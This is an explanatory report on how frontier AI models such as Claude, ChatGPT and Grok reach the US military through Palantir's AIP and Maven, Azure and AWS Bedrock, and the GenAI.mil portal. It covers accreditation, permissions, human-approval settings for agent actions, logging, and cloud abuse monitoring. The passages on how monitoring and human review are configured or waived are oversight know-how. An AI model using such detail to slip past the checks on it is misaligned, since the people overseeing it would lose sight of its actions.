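# How Integrators and Cloud Platforms Deliver Frontier AI Models to Militaries

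## How does a commercial AI model reach a military user?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models. All four companies have won business from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025). But soldiers and intelligence analysts often use these models through another company. This may be an integrator such as Palantir, which builds models into larger software systems; a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs the computers; a data firm such as Scale AI; or a weapons maker.

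Anthropic has the fullest public record, because it sued after the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" in March 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Many of the court's facts about these arrangements come from declarations from Anthropic's side, which the government did not dispute.

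### Following one request

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run it. On their own, the weights turn input text into output text. They contain none of the customer's files and have no connection to other systems until someone builds one. The configuration is everything people set around the weights to shape the model's behaviour: standing instructions, filters, data connections, tools, permissions and the choice of version.

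Palantir, Anthropic and AWS announced one such arrangement in November 2024. Analysts would use Claude from inside Palantir's data platform, on a system with approval for Secret information and with AWS as the host, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*. Palantir later named the parts: its own Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects language models to a customer's data, and two AWS services for running models, SageMaker and Bedrock. Suppose an analyst on that system wants to know which of several foreign depots received unusual deliveries this month. In outline, the request travels like this:

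1. The analyst types the question into an application built on Palantir's software. No language model is involved yet. The application looks up which records this analyst has permission to see.
2. The application assembles a prompt. It puts the question together with relevant records from the military's databases and with standing instructions that Palantir or the customer wrote earlier. The data is the Pentagon's, and the machinery that selects it is Palantir's.
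3. The application sends the prompt to a copy of Claude running on AWS computers, and the model generates a reply from that text. Anthropic trained the model, but it receives nothing at this point.
4. The reply goes back to Palantir's application, which displays it. If the permissions allow, the application can also act on it, by running another search or filling in a form in another system. Software that repeats this loop with little supervision is what the industry calls an agent.

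Three organisations handled the question while it was being processed: the analyst's unit, Palantir and AWS. Anthropic had finished its part before the analyst logged on. The District Court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and that its role is "limited to providing the model" to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor (the company that contracts directly with the government).

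Other models have replaced Claude at the third step, underneath the same Palantir application. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all the Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago". Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael also described how users of Maven, Palantir's military intelligence and planning software, had taken to ChatGPT and Grok.

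### Why developers went through other companies

Ordinary customers reach Claude or ChatGPT over the internet, on servers that the developer rents and controls. This arrangement doesn't work for Secret information because the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the Pentagon's rules for cloud services, requires a cloud service at this level to run on infrastructure separate from everything else the provider operates. Users reach it over private links to the military's Secret network. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) limits such services to providers already under contract to the Pentagon or another federal agency. Someone therefore has to install a copy of the model on machines that meet these conditions. Anthropic had no such machines in 2024, but AWS did.

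Staffing is a second obstacle. To host Secret data, a provider must have, or show that it can get, a facility clearance (the government's finding that a company can handle classified material) and cleared employees, including top corporate management. The employees must be US citizens, and at least five must have passed the most thorough grade of background investigation so that they can meet officials at a higher level. Anthropic eventually got a Top Secret facility clearance of its own, after 18 months of vetting according to the District Court. Developers replace their models several times in that time.

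Companies also have to handle the paperwork of selling to the government. Axios observed in 2024 that companies that had already mastered public-sector contracting had a head start in AI. Palantir and AWS are two such companies. None of these barriers is permanent, as Anthropic's clearance shows. But a clearance doesn't provide the computers on the Secret network or the application where analysts already keep their data, and the Pentagon kept using Claude Gov through partners.

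### Impact Levels and FedRAMP

Two approval systems determine where a cloud service may operate. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers the whole US government. An accredited outside assessor checks a cloud product against a standard list of security controls, at a Low, Moderate or High baseline. The Pentagon starts from that result, adds its own controls, and assigns the service an Impact Level (IL) based on how sensitive the information it handles is.

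| Level | What it covers | How Pentagon users connect | Starting baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other unclassified material without special controls | Internet | FedRAMP Moderate |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to protect | Mostly private links to the military's unclassified network | FedRAMP Moderate |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national-security systems | As for IL4 | FedRAMP High |
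| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Private links to the Secret network | FedRAMP High, with extra controls for classified data |

The numbering skips levels 1 and 3 because DISA merged them into neighbouring levels, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*. The scale doesn't cover Top Secret work, for which the intelligence agencies offer their own approved clouds.

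Approval comes in two steps. DISA first grants a provisional authorization, which covers one cloud service rather than the company selling it. The official responsible for the military system that will use the service then accepts the remaining risk by issuing an authority to operate. At IL4 and above, some part of the Pentagon must also sponsor the application, so a developer needs an interested military customer before it can be approved.

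New vendors save time by building on an approved cloud service. DISA lets software that runs on another company's authorized cloud inherit the security controls that the cloud already meets. The software still needs its own authorization, but most of the preparatory work is already done. AWS advertises its authorization to military customers as a reusable certification that shortens their own approvals. The company holding the Pentagon contract is responsible for the compliance of every underlying cloud service.

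These security approvals cover who has access, where the data is stored, and who has passed a background check. They don't cover the quality of a model's answers. According to the District Court, cloud providers and the Pentagon also tested each new Claude model before operational use, with prompts that imitated real tasks. Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests.

New FedRAMP rules turn Low, Moderate and High into classes B, C and D, add a transitional class A, and replace "authorization" with "certification", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Agreements from 2024 and 2025 use the old names. The table and staffing rules above follow the January 2025 edition of the Pentagon's guide. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing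 SRG*, a vendor's summary, lists a newer release from December 2025, so individual requirements may have changed.

### FedStart, or borrowing an accreditation

Palantir sells inherited approval through its FedStart programme, which lets another software company run its product inside an environment that Palantir has already had approved under FedRAMP and the Impact Levels. In its brochure, Palantir (2023) offered to host applications delivered in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The environment provides the encryption, vulnerability scanning, boundary protection, change management and incident response that assessors look for.

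Anthropic joined in April 2025, seeking FedRAMP High and IL5 approval for the Claude application, the chat interface and associated features that it sells to businesses. Palantir announced that Google Cloud would host the application, which could call on the model through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's equivalent, Vertex AI. A civil servant using the application might therefore depend on four companies: Anthropic for the application and the model, Palantir for the accredited environment, Google for the computers running the application, and, in some configurations, Amazon for the computers running the model.

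Google took part because it wanted to certify its ordinary US cloud infrastructure for government use. Many providers instead serve the government from a separate "government cloud", which tends to lag behind the commercial one. Google Cloud reported that 140 of its services had FedRAMP High accreditation and that it had committed to bringing its entire US cloud to IL5.

An integrator's control varies from deal to deal. In the traced request, Palantir built what the analyst saw and decided what reached the model. Under FedStart, Anthropic designs the application and Palantir runs the compliant environment around it. The FedStart announcement was a sales document that promised availability "in the coming months" and gave no evidence of use. The District Court noted that the General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorized Claude in June 2025 for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 work, but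 that finding does not specify which hosting arrangement the authorization covered.

### Four routes

Deliveries of frontier models to the US military follow four basic patterns.

Under direct supply, the developer contracts directly with the Pentagon. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic's two-year award was worth up to $200 million. A developer with a direct contract can still rely on other companies to host its model. While Anthropic held its award, Claude Gov was reaching Pentagon users on partners' platforms.

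A cloud provider can also sell the model as one of its own services. The provider runs the model on its computers and charges for access, as Amazon does through Bedrock. The customer, or a contractor working for the customer, writes the application that sends prompts to the model.

An integrator's platform includes more of the system. The user opens Palantir's AIP or Maven and finds a language model among the tools, already connected to data. The integrator chooses which models to offer and builds most of the system around them.

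A developer that publishes its model's weights has almost no part in delivering the model to a military. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and Scale AI used them to make a military version, Defense Llama. A contractor with a copy of the weights can retrain the model and run it on any machine with enough computing power. The developer keeps only the rights set out in its licence.

Real systems mix these patterns. The 2024 arrangement put a model from a cloud service inside an integrator's platform, and a company that supplies its model directly still needs a data centre to run it in. For any particular system, it helps to establish which company hosts the running copy of the model and which one writes the configuration.

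### GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own portal

GenAI.mil comes closest to delivering models without an integrator. The Pentagon opened the website on 9 December 2025 to give its more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models for everyday work. Users log in and pick a product. Google's Gemini for Government was the only choice at first, and *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reported the addition of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash in April. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. Grok for Government comes from Starshield AI, part of the company Elon Musk formed by merging xAI with SpaceX. ChatGPT Mil opened with GPT-5.4 Terra, and version 5.6 was due soon after, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

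Here the government does much of the work that an integrator would otherwise do. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defense official called the preparation "arduous". Someone must find the computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask for. DISA builds this environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might enter it or the model might get out of it. Preparing ChatGPT took from February to the end of August, although in June an OpenAI official expected to finish in early July. The resulting version runs separately from the commercial one. Fortune (2026) reported that it keeps data inside its own environment and that OpenAI does not train models on that data.

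All three products are authorized only up to IL5, so users may not put classified information into them. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they do not want the portal's models used for combat. The models are intended for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

Accounts of what the portal can do conflict. One official told Vincent that it has no API (the channel through which other software can call a model), no way to build agents and no access to the user's inbox. The same official pays for Claude at home and uses it to do four hours of office work in 20 minutes. Yet the Pentagon has said that its workforce used GenAI.mil to build 100,000 agents. Both accounts may be true if the Pentagon counts a chatbot with saved instructions as an agent and the official means software that acts in other systems.

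The number of users is also uncertain, though it is large by any count. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million people had used the portal and about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. He said about 80,000 people in the department were using such tools when the second Trump administration began, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*. The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Mazol may have been quoting an old total, since the 1.7 million figure had already appeared in the Pentagon's announcement of 31 August, according to MeriTalk.

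Claude is missing from the portal because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the terms of use. Anthropic's contracts already bound its partners to its restrictions on military use of Claude on their platforms. When Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss GenAI.mil in the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked for a term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The District Court dated the Pentagon's demand to those talks, so the dispute began over a new deployment on the Pentagon's own platform, when Claude was already in use on other companies' systems.

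The Pentagon plans to go beyond the older arrangements on classified networks. Mazol said it will extend frontier models to its Secret and Top Secret networks and to special access programs, which restrict information even among people with clearances.

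## What does Palantir do with a model inside its platform and Maven?

On GenAI.mil, a user picks a chatbot by name. A user of Palantir's software more often opens an application for a particular job, such as tracking supplies or planning a strike, and the application uses a language model for part of the work. Fortune (2026) described Palantir as the main channel through which the Pentagon had been using Claude. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told the magazine, referring to large language models such as Claude and GPT.

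AIP is the layer of that stack that handles language models. Palantir's Maven Smart System reaches language models through AIP, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an overview by CSIS, a Washington think tank that had access to unpublished Palantir documents. Palantir publishes extensive AIP documentation for companies and governments, but the settings on classified military systems are not public. The documentation is therefore a reasonable guide to how Maven handles a model, though not to any particular unit's configuration.

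### The ontology

A military keeps its records in many databases, often in formats that don't match. Palantir's software maps them into a single structure that the company calls an ontology. Palantir's *Core concepts* defines the ontology's main components. An object type stands for a kind of thing or event, such as a depot. A property is a characteristic, such as the depot's location. A link type connects two object types, and an action type sets out a change that users can make. Apart from the actions, the ontology resembles a set of spreadsheets in which each object type is a table, each object a row, and each property a column, and the links join one table to another.

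For the analyst with the question about foreign depots, an ontology might have object types for depots, deliveries and vehicles, with a link from each delivery to its depot. An action type might let the analyst request drone surveillance of a depot.

Palantir's *The Ontology system* describes an ontology's objects as its "nouns" and its actions as its "verbs". Actions can write changes back to other operational systems in real time, so a language model with access to them can make changes in those systems as well as describe things. Palantir's military example is an ontology that connects information about the readiness of deployed forces to the processes for reconnaissance and target selection.

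This mapping doesn't depend on which language model the customer uses. It limits every model in the same way, because a model can't look up a kind of record that nobody has mapped or given it access to.

### Choosing a model

AIP offers models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, among others, and customers can connect their own. The customer's administrators decide which ones their staff can use. According to Palantir's *Enable AIP features*, each model family appears in a control panel as enabled, disabled or disallowed. An administrator can switch on a disabled family after accepting its terms and conditions. If a family is disallowed, for legal, geographical or infrastructure reasons, Palantir's support staff have to configure it before anyone can use it. Administrators can also limit a family to certain organisations within the customer.

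The choice of model depends on the network's security level and the cloud that hosts the model. Palantir's public list includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra through Microsoft's Azure at IL2, IL4 and IL5, and through Amazon's Bedrock at IL4 and IL5. Grok 4.6, which Palantir labels experimental, is available at all three levels through AWS's government cloud. Palantir hosts some open-weight models itself, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The list has no column for IL6, so it doesn't show which models run on classified networks.

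A builder (the person who assembles an application on the platform) can easily swap a model across many functions at once. Checking whether the applications still work takes longer. Palantir supplies a tool for this, AIP Evals, which runs the same test cases on different models. Palantir warns administrators that simply switching off a model family breaks the workflows that rely on it.

### From question to answer

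Builders can assemble functions in AIP Logic without programming. A function is a chain of blocks, each of which takes an input and passes on an output. Many blocks are ordinary software, such as one that repeats a step for every item in a list and another that follows different paths depending on whether a condition is true. Palantir's *Blocks* describes the block that calls a language model as the "heart" of the product.

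For that block, the builder writes a prompt, chooses tools and specifies the form of the output. Palantir recommends starting the prompt with the task, then describing the data the model will need and when it should use each tool. The tools let the model search selected object types, apply actions, call other functions and use a calculator. The builder can limit a search to particular properties, so the model might receive the date and size of each delivery but not the source of the report.

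The model can only request a tool call, which AIP then runs. To answer the analyst's question, the model outputs a request for this month's deliveries. AIP runs the search under the analyst's permissions and returns the results to the model, which may then request figures for earlier months before it writes an answer. Some models have built-in support for this exchange and can make several requests at once. For other models, AIP inserts instructions into the prompt, and a chatbot using one of them can call only one tool at a time, according to Palantir's *Tools*.

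The permissions keep the model from reading records that the analyst may not read, but they don't cover its output. Palantir warns builders in *AIP Logic* that restrictions on rows and columns apply only when the model reads the data, not to its answer or to any changes it composes. A summary of restricted deliveries could therefore end up in a record that a colleague with fewer permissions can open. To prevent this, the builder has to add a marking or a classification-based control that protects the data downstream. Builders also have to decide whether an automated agent inherits its permissions from a human user or from a project.

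### Who approves an action

When builders configure an application, they decide whether a person checks the model's work before anything changes. AIP Logic can apply a function's changes automatically or hold them for human review, and a chatbot can run an action automatically or wait for the user to confirm it. On Palantir's user forum, a reply to AryanThadani02's question *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?* explained that in the manual setting the agent fills in the details of the action and asks the user to confirm. This is quicker for users than filling in the form themselves, but it also makes it easier to approve the action without checking carefully. Builders can also take the decision away from the model by using a block that always performs the same action at that point in the chain.

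Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, said in May 2026 that a human stays in the loop but that the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* also reports an example from another Palantir representative, in which the platform sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Ordinary software can send such a message, so a highly automated strike need not involve a language model.

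### What the platform records

AIP can give customers detailed records of how their staff use a model. Palantir's *AIP observability* describes logs that include prompts, errors and token usage (a measure of how much text the model processed). Traces link each model call to the searches and actions around it. The run history goes back seven days, and customers can export their logs to a dataset for analysis. Palantir's *AIP architecture* also describes a log of every action by a human user or an AI agent. Users can open a view of the reasoning that led to a chatbot's answer below the answer itself.

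Permissions within the platform determine who can read the logs. According to Palantir's *AIP security and privacy*, the company secures technical and contractual guarantees that outside model hosts discard prompts and answers immediately, that their staff cannot see them, and that nobody uses them to retrain the hosted models. These are Palantir's own assurances about its standard service. They protect the customer's secrets, but they also mean that the evidence of how people use a model stays only with Palantir's platform and the customer.

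### What the language model does in Maven

People often use the name Maven for both a Pentagon programme and Palantir's software, the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at a time when its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main industrial partner soon afterwards. The programme still includes separate work on recognising targets in images, and the Maven Smart System displays the results alongside many other kinds of data. Because the name covers all of this, it is easy to credit a language model with work that other parts of the system do.

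| Part | Its work in the Maven Smart System |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | Finds possible targets in drone video and satellite images and marks them on the screen |
| Ordinary software | Combines data feeds on one map, ranks the available aircraft and weapons for a strike, and passes on the order |
| Language model | Answers questions in plain language, reads documents, looks for patterns across many detections and suggests courses of action |
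| People | Check the image labels, choose the target and the weapon, and order the strike |

CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations in which the user selects a target that image recognition has found. The software compares the nearby aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds. A language model could help at several points, but the sequence doesn't require one.

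Much of Maven's benefit comes from combining data. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Claude reached Palantir's classified systems only in November 2024, so image recognition and data integration probably account for most of that gain.

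The language model works mostly on text and on the output of the other parts. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible responses. They can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from image recognition. For example, a model given a month of detections of trucks at a depot might find that they arrive only at night.

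CSIS names three tools that give Maven's users access to language models. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that a user uploads. Maven Agent Studio offers assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets staff build and test functions like those described above without programming. A language model also supports a library of disclosure policies, which helps officials work out what intelligence they may share with allies. This work is slow, involves a lot of paperwork and is unrelated to choosing targets.

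### How much of an application is the model?

People at Palantir told the news site Semafor that language models usually make up about 10% to 20% of a customised application (Albergotti, 2026, *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*). The models often make a program easier to use, or search data for things that fixed rules would miss. Albergotti used the estimate to argue that Claude had played no meaningful role in the US raid on Caracas.

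The figure is weak evidence. Albergotti does not say whether it is a percentage of lines of code, features, computing time or something else. Palantir also has a commercial reason to present the model as a minor, replaceable part of its product. Even a small component can matter a great deal if it speeds up the slowest step. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Neither estimate comes with a published measurement, but they are compatible because Palantir's describes the size of the component and the official's describes its effect.

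### What a user can ask for

Since 2023, Palantir has given public demonstrations of how a military user might talk to such a system. In the first, according to Vice, a fictional operator who monitors eastern Europe receives an alert that an enemy is massing equipment near friendly forces. The operator asks a chatbot for more details and then asks it to guess which enemy units these might be. The operator then uses the chatbot to send a drone for a closer look, produce several plans of attack and organise the jamming of enemy communications.

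Most of these requests involve several parts of the platform. A language model guesses at the unit and drafts the plans, while image recognition software identifies a vehicle in the drone's pictures. Sending the drone is an action, for which the model fills in the details and the software transmits the order, with or without a human confirming it first. The 2023 video is poor evidence of what Maven could do at the time because, as CSIS points out, it illustrated features that Palantir planned to build.

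Palantir's examples from March 2026 are closer to a working product. In one, another company's AI system detected objects, and Maven took in the results so that users could ask an AIP agent about them in ordinary language. In another, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Palantir chose these examples to promote its software, and they don't include error rates. But they match Batir's account of a language model that interprets detections from other systems.

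### Claude in AIP, and what replaced it

Anthropic and Palantir announced in a joint press release in November 2024 that the Claude 3 and 3.5 models had become available in AIP earlier that month. The models ran on Amazon's cloud, inside Palantir's IL6 environment. The companies expected officials to use Claude to process large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and make better-informed decisions in urgent situations "while preserving their decision-making authorities".

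The only figures in the release came from a commercial customer, an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents to automate much of its underwriting, cutting a two-week process to three hours. The release contained no military results, and intelligence work differs from underwriting in many ways.

Claude then became the only frontier model behind Maven's language features. Commercial customers of AIP could choose from a catalogue of models, but few were available on classified networks, and Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models there. Emil Michael of the Pentagon later said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". He said connecting other vendors' models to the protected systems took a lot of work.

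Judging by Michael's remarks in September 2026, Maven now runs ChatGPT and Grok instead of Claude. He said users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them", as Vincent reported. Michael did not give version numbers or test results, and the department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time. Google has also agreed to supply its technology for classified networks, but Michael did not mention Gemini among the models Maven's users had tried.

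### Maven's growth

The Maven Smart System was still a prototype with a limited number of operators when the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract in May 2024. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that the money would extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation), the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, would also have access. Palantir planned from the start to integrate other companies' AI under the contract.

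The system had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, when the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon can order under the contract, so it doesn't show how much Palantir has received. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. The Marine Corps expanded its own licences on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

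Maven has also replaced older systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff had previously worked across "eight or nine systems", moving detections between them by hand. In September the Pentagon's AI chief put the number replaced at "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). These counts are loose, but they help explain why Palantir would be hard to remove. A unit that gave up Maven would lose the system that combines its data, maps and orders, but it could change language models and keep that system.

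In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record, with a formal place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. Feinberg wrote that this status would provide "the stable funding and resourcing necessary" for the system's development, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). By then every combatant command was using Maven. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for fiscal year 2027 for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles.

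In his memo, Feinberg also moved all oversight of the Maven Smart System to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, as Newsroom America reported. Before the memo, that office had paid for the licences and managed the text-based functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had produced the image-recognition models and handled other work on imagery and maps.

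Officials often cite the war with Iran as proof of what Maven can do. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, and Stanley credited it with helping them strike 13,000 in 38 days. These totals measure pace, but not how many of the targets were correct or how much of the speed came from Claude or any other language model.

Further growth depends partly on secure computers. Mazol called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges and said the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme under which contractors would operate government-owned data centres. Mazol also wants computing equipment in containers that can travel with forces in the field.

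### NATO's version

NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from NATO's communications and information agency (NCIA), confirms the purchase. Staff officers can use it to look up anything from a friendly unit's supplies to social-media reports of local unrest, according to Breaking Defense (2025). They can also add analytical tools from companies other than Palantir. AFCEA reported that by 2026 a NATO innovation programme had chosen ten more prototypes, from an initial 425 applications, to connect to the system.

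NATO's Maven system can use models from the French company Mistral AI and from Meta, with others planned, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Palantir therefore supplies much the same platform to NATO and the Pentagon, but with models from different developers. The NATO version met all of Allied Command Operations' technical requirements on 22 June 2026. NATO's security board separately cleared it for the alliance's classified network, where staff may now use it for both exercises and real missions.

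## What do Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds supply, and what do they control?

Palantir publicly lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as available for sensitive unclassified work through Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock. OpenAI trained the model, but each cloud provider runs a copy, bills for it, filters its inputs and outputs, and sets the date it stops working. The rules on storing and reviewing a question also depend on which cloud handles it, though an analyst using Palantir's software has little reason to care which one it is.

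### A copy in someone else's data centre

AWS divides its cloud into regions, each a separate group of data centres. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team has one account for each model developer in each region. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software for running and training it into that account. The developer has no access to the account, so it cannot read the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers.

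Azure works in much the same way. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment, with no connection to ChatGPT or any other service OpenAI operates. Microsoft promises customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts or answers, or use them to improve its models. Customers pay for the models through their Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft provides support.

Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models because it has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. The two companies had an exclusive partnership from 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, until 2026, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Amazon sells models from many developers, including its own, through a single interface.

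Both companies also offer services for customers who want to do more of the work themselves. With Amazon's SageMaker, the customer sets up the machines and chooses a model to run on them. Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning lets an agency train and run open-weight models or bring its own model.

### The terms of sale

On Azure, the customer accepts Microsoft's terms. Microsoft permits every use consistent with its Product Terms and Code of Conduct, and decides who is eligible for the models it restricts.

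Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises public-sector customers to confirm that the developer's own policy allows what they plan to do, and warns that policies may limit surveillance, facial recognition, predictive policing and other uses. Some of these limits are absolute, but customers can ask the developer for exceptions to others. Customers of GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work, also have to accept an end-user licence before they can use a model. AWS says they do this through an ordinary AWS account linked to their government one.

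A developer on Bedrock can therefore forbid a use in its own terms with the customer, but on Azure it depends on Microsoft to add the restriction to Microsoft's terms.

### Filters and abuse monitoring on Azure

Microsoft's commercial service has two layers of protection. The first is a set of filters that check each prompt and answer for harmful content as the model works. Any customer can adjust how strict the filters are, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn them partly or fully off. Only customers with a Microsoft account team, or in an eligible programme, can apply for that approval.

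These filters are separate from the model's tendency to refuse. The Intercept (2026) found that the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. Turning off Azure's filters would not remove a refusal that OpenAI trained into the model.

The second layer is abuse monitoring, which looks for signs of misuse across many requests. When software detects a suspicious pattern, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. Other AI models do most of the reviewing, but authorized Microsoft employees can also read flagged material. Microsoft requires these employees to get a manager's approval and use secured workstations.

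Customers with sensitive data can apply for a waiver from human review. If it is granted, Microsoft stops storing their prompts for that review, and its employees do not read them. Automated checks may continue, and if they find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on. The customer can confirm the waiver by checking that the account's "ContentLogging" setting is "false".

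### What changes on the government version

Microsoft does not enable every abuse-monitoring feature in Azure Government, its separate cloud for US public bodies and their contractors. It instead makes customers responsible for "reasonable technical and operational measures" to detect misuse. The automatic filters are on by default, but customers can apply to change them.

Microsoft also says that none of the Azure OpenAI features it has enabled in Azure Government store customer data at rest (on a disk after the request finishes). Human reviewers of the commercial system rely on stored prompts, so Microsoft's staff probably do not review prompts in Azure Government, although Microsoft does not say this directly.

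This arrangement makes sense for security, because a military would not want a contractor's employees reading its plans after a filter mistook them for a threat of violence. But the organisation that might misuse the model is also responsible for detecting it. A separate office in a large department could do this job well, but Microsoft's terms do not require one.

Less is public about the Secret and Top Secret versions. Microsoft has promised that prompts and answers in its Top Secret cloud stay inside that cloud and that OpenAI cannot see them. In January 2026, when Microsoft announced a new model for both classified clouds, it said it planned better "observability" and "safety guardrails", so it evidently considered the existing tools incomplete.

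### Amazon's monitoring rules, and a fight over Claude Fable 5

Amazon's rules changed sharply during 2026. In April, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* still described a fully automatic system. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text by type of harm, looked for violations of Amazon's policies and the model developer's. AWS did not store prompts or answers, and no person read them. Amazon might give the model developer anonymised figures from the classifiers, but not the text.

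On 9 June Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon offered them on Bedrock within minutes. Customers could use them only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that this removed the main reason for buying Claude through Amazon, since the data would leave Amazon's "security boundary". InfoQ (2026) reported that customers' security teams had no advance notice. Their existing alerts could miss the change because the newer part of Bedrock sent its records to a different log.

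Amazon later moved the reviewing in-house. AWS now calls the sharing arrangement "legacy" and offers a mode in which its own staff may read stored material. AWS says some developers require human review by Amazon as a condition of access to their models.

By October, AWS was keeping all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and people could review anything its classifiers flagged. For most OpenAI models, it kept only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and checked it automatically. Eligible customers can ask to use OpenAI's models with no retention. Members of a special programme are exempt from retention for the Fable models until 31 December 2026. Amazon does not share the stored text with Anthropic or OpenAI.

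The episode is good evidence that a developer can influence monitoring on a cloud it doesn't run, because the developer can refuse to supply a new model until the provider agrees. It also suggests that the developer doesn't have to read the prompts itself. But these are Amazon's general rules, and Amazon doesn't say whether the 30-day storage applies in GovCloud or the classified regions.

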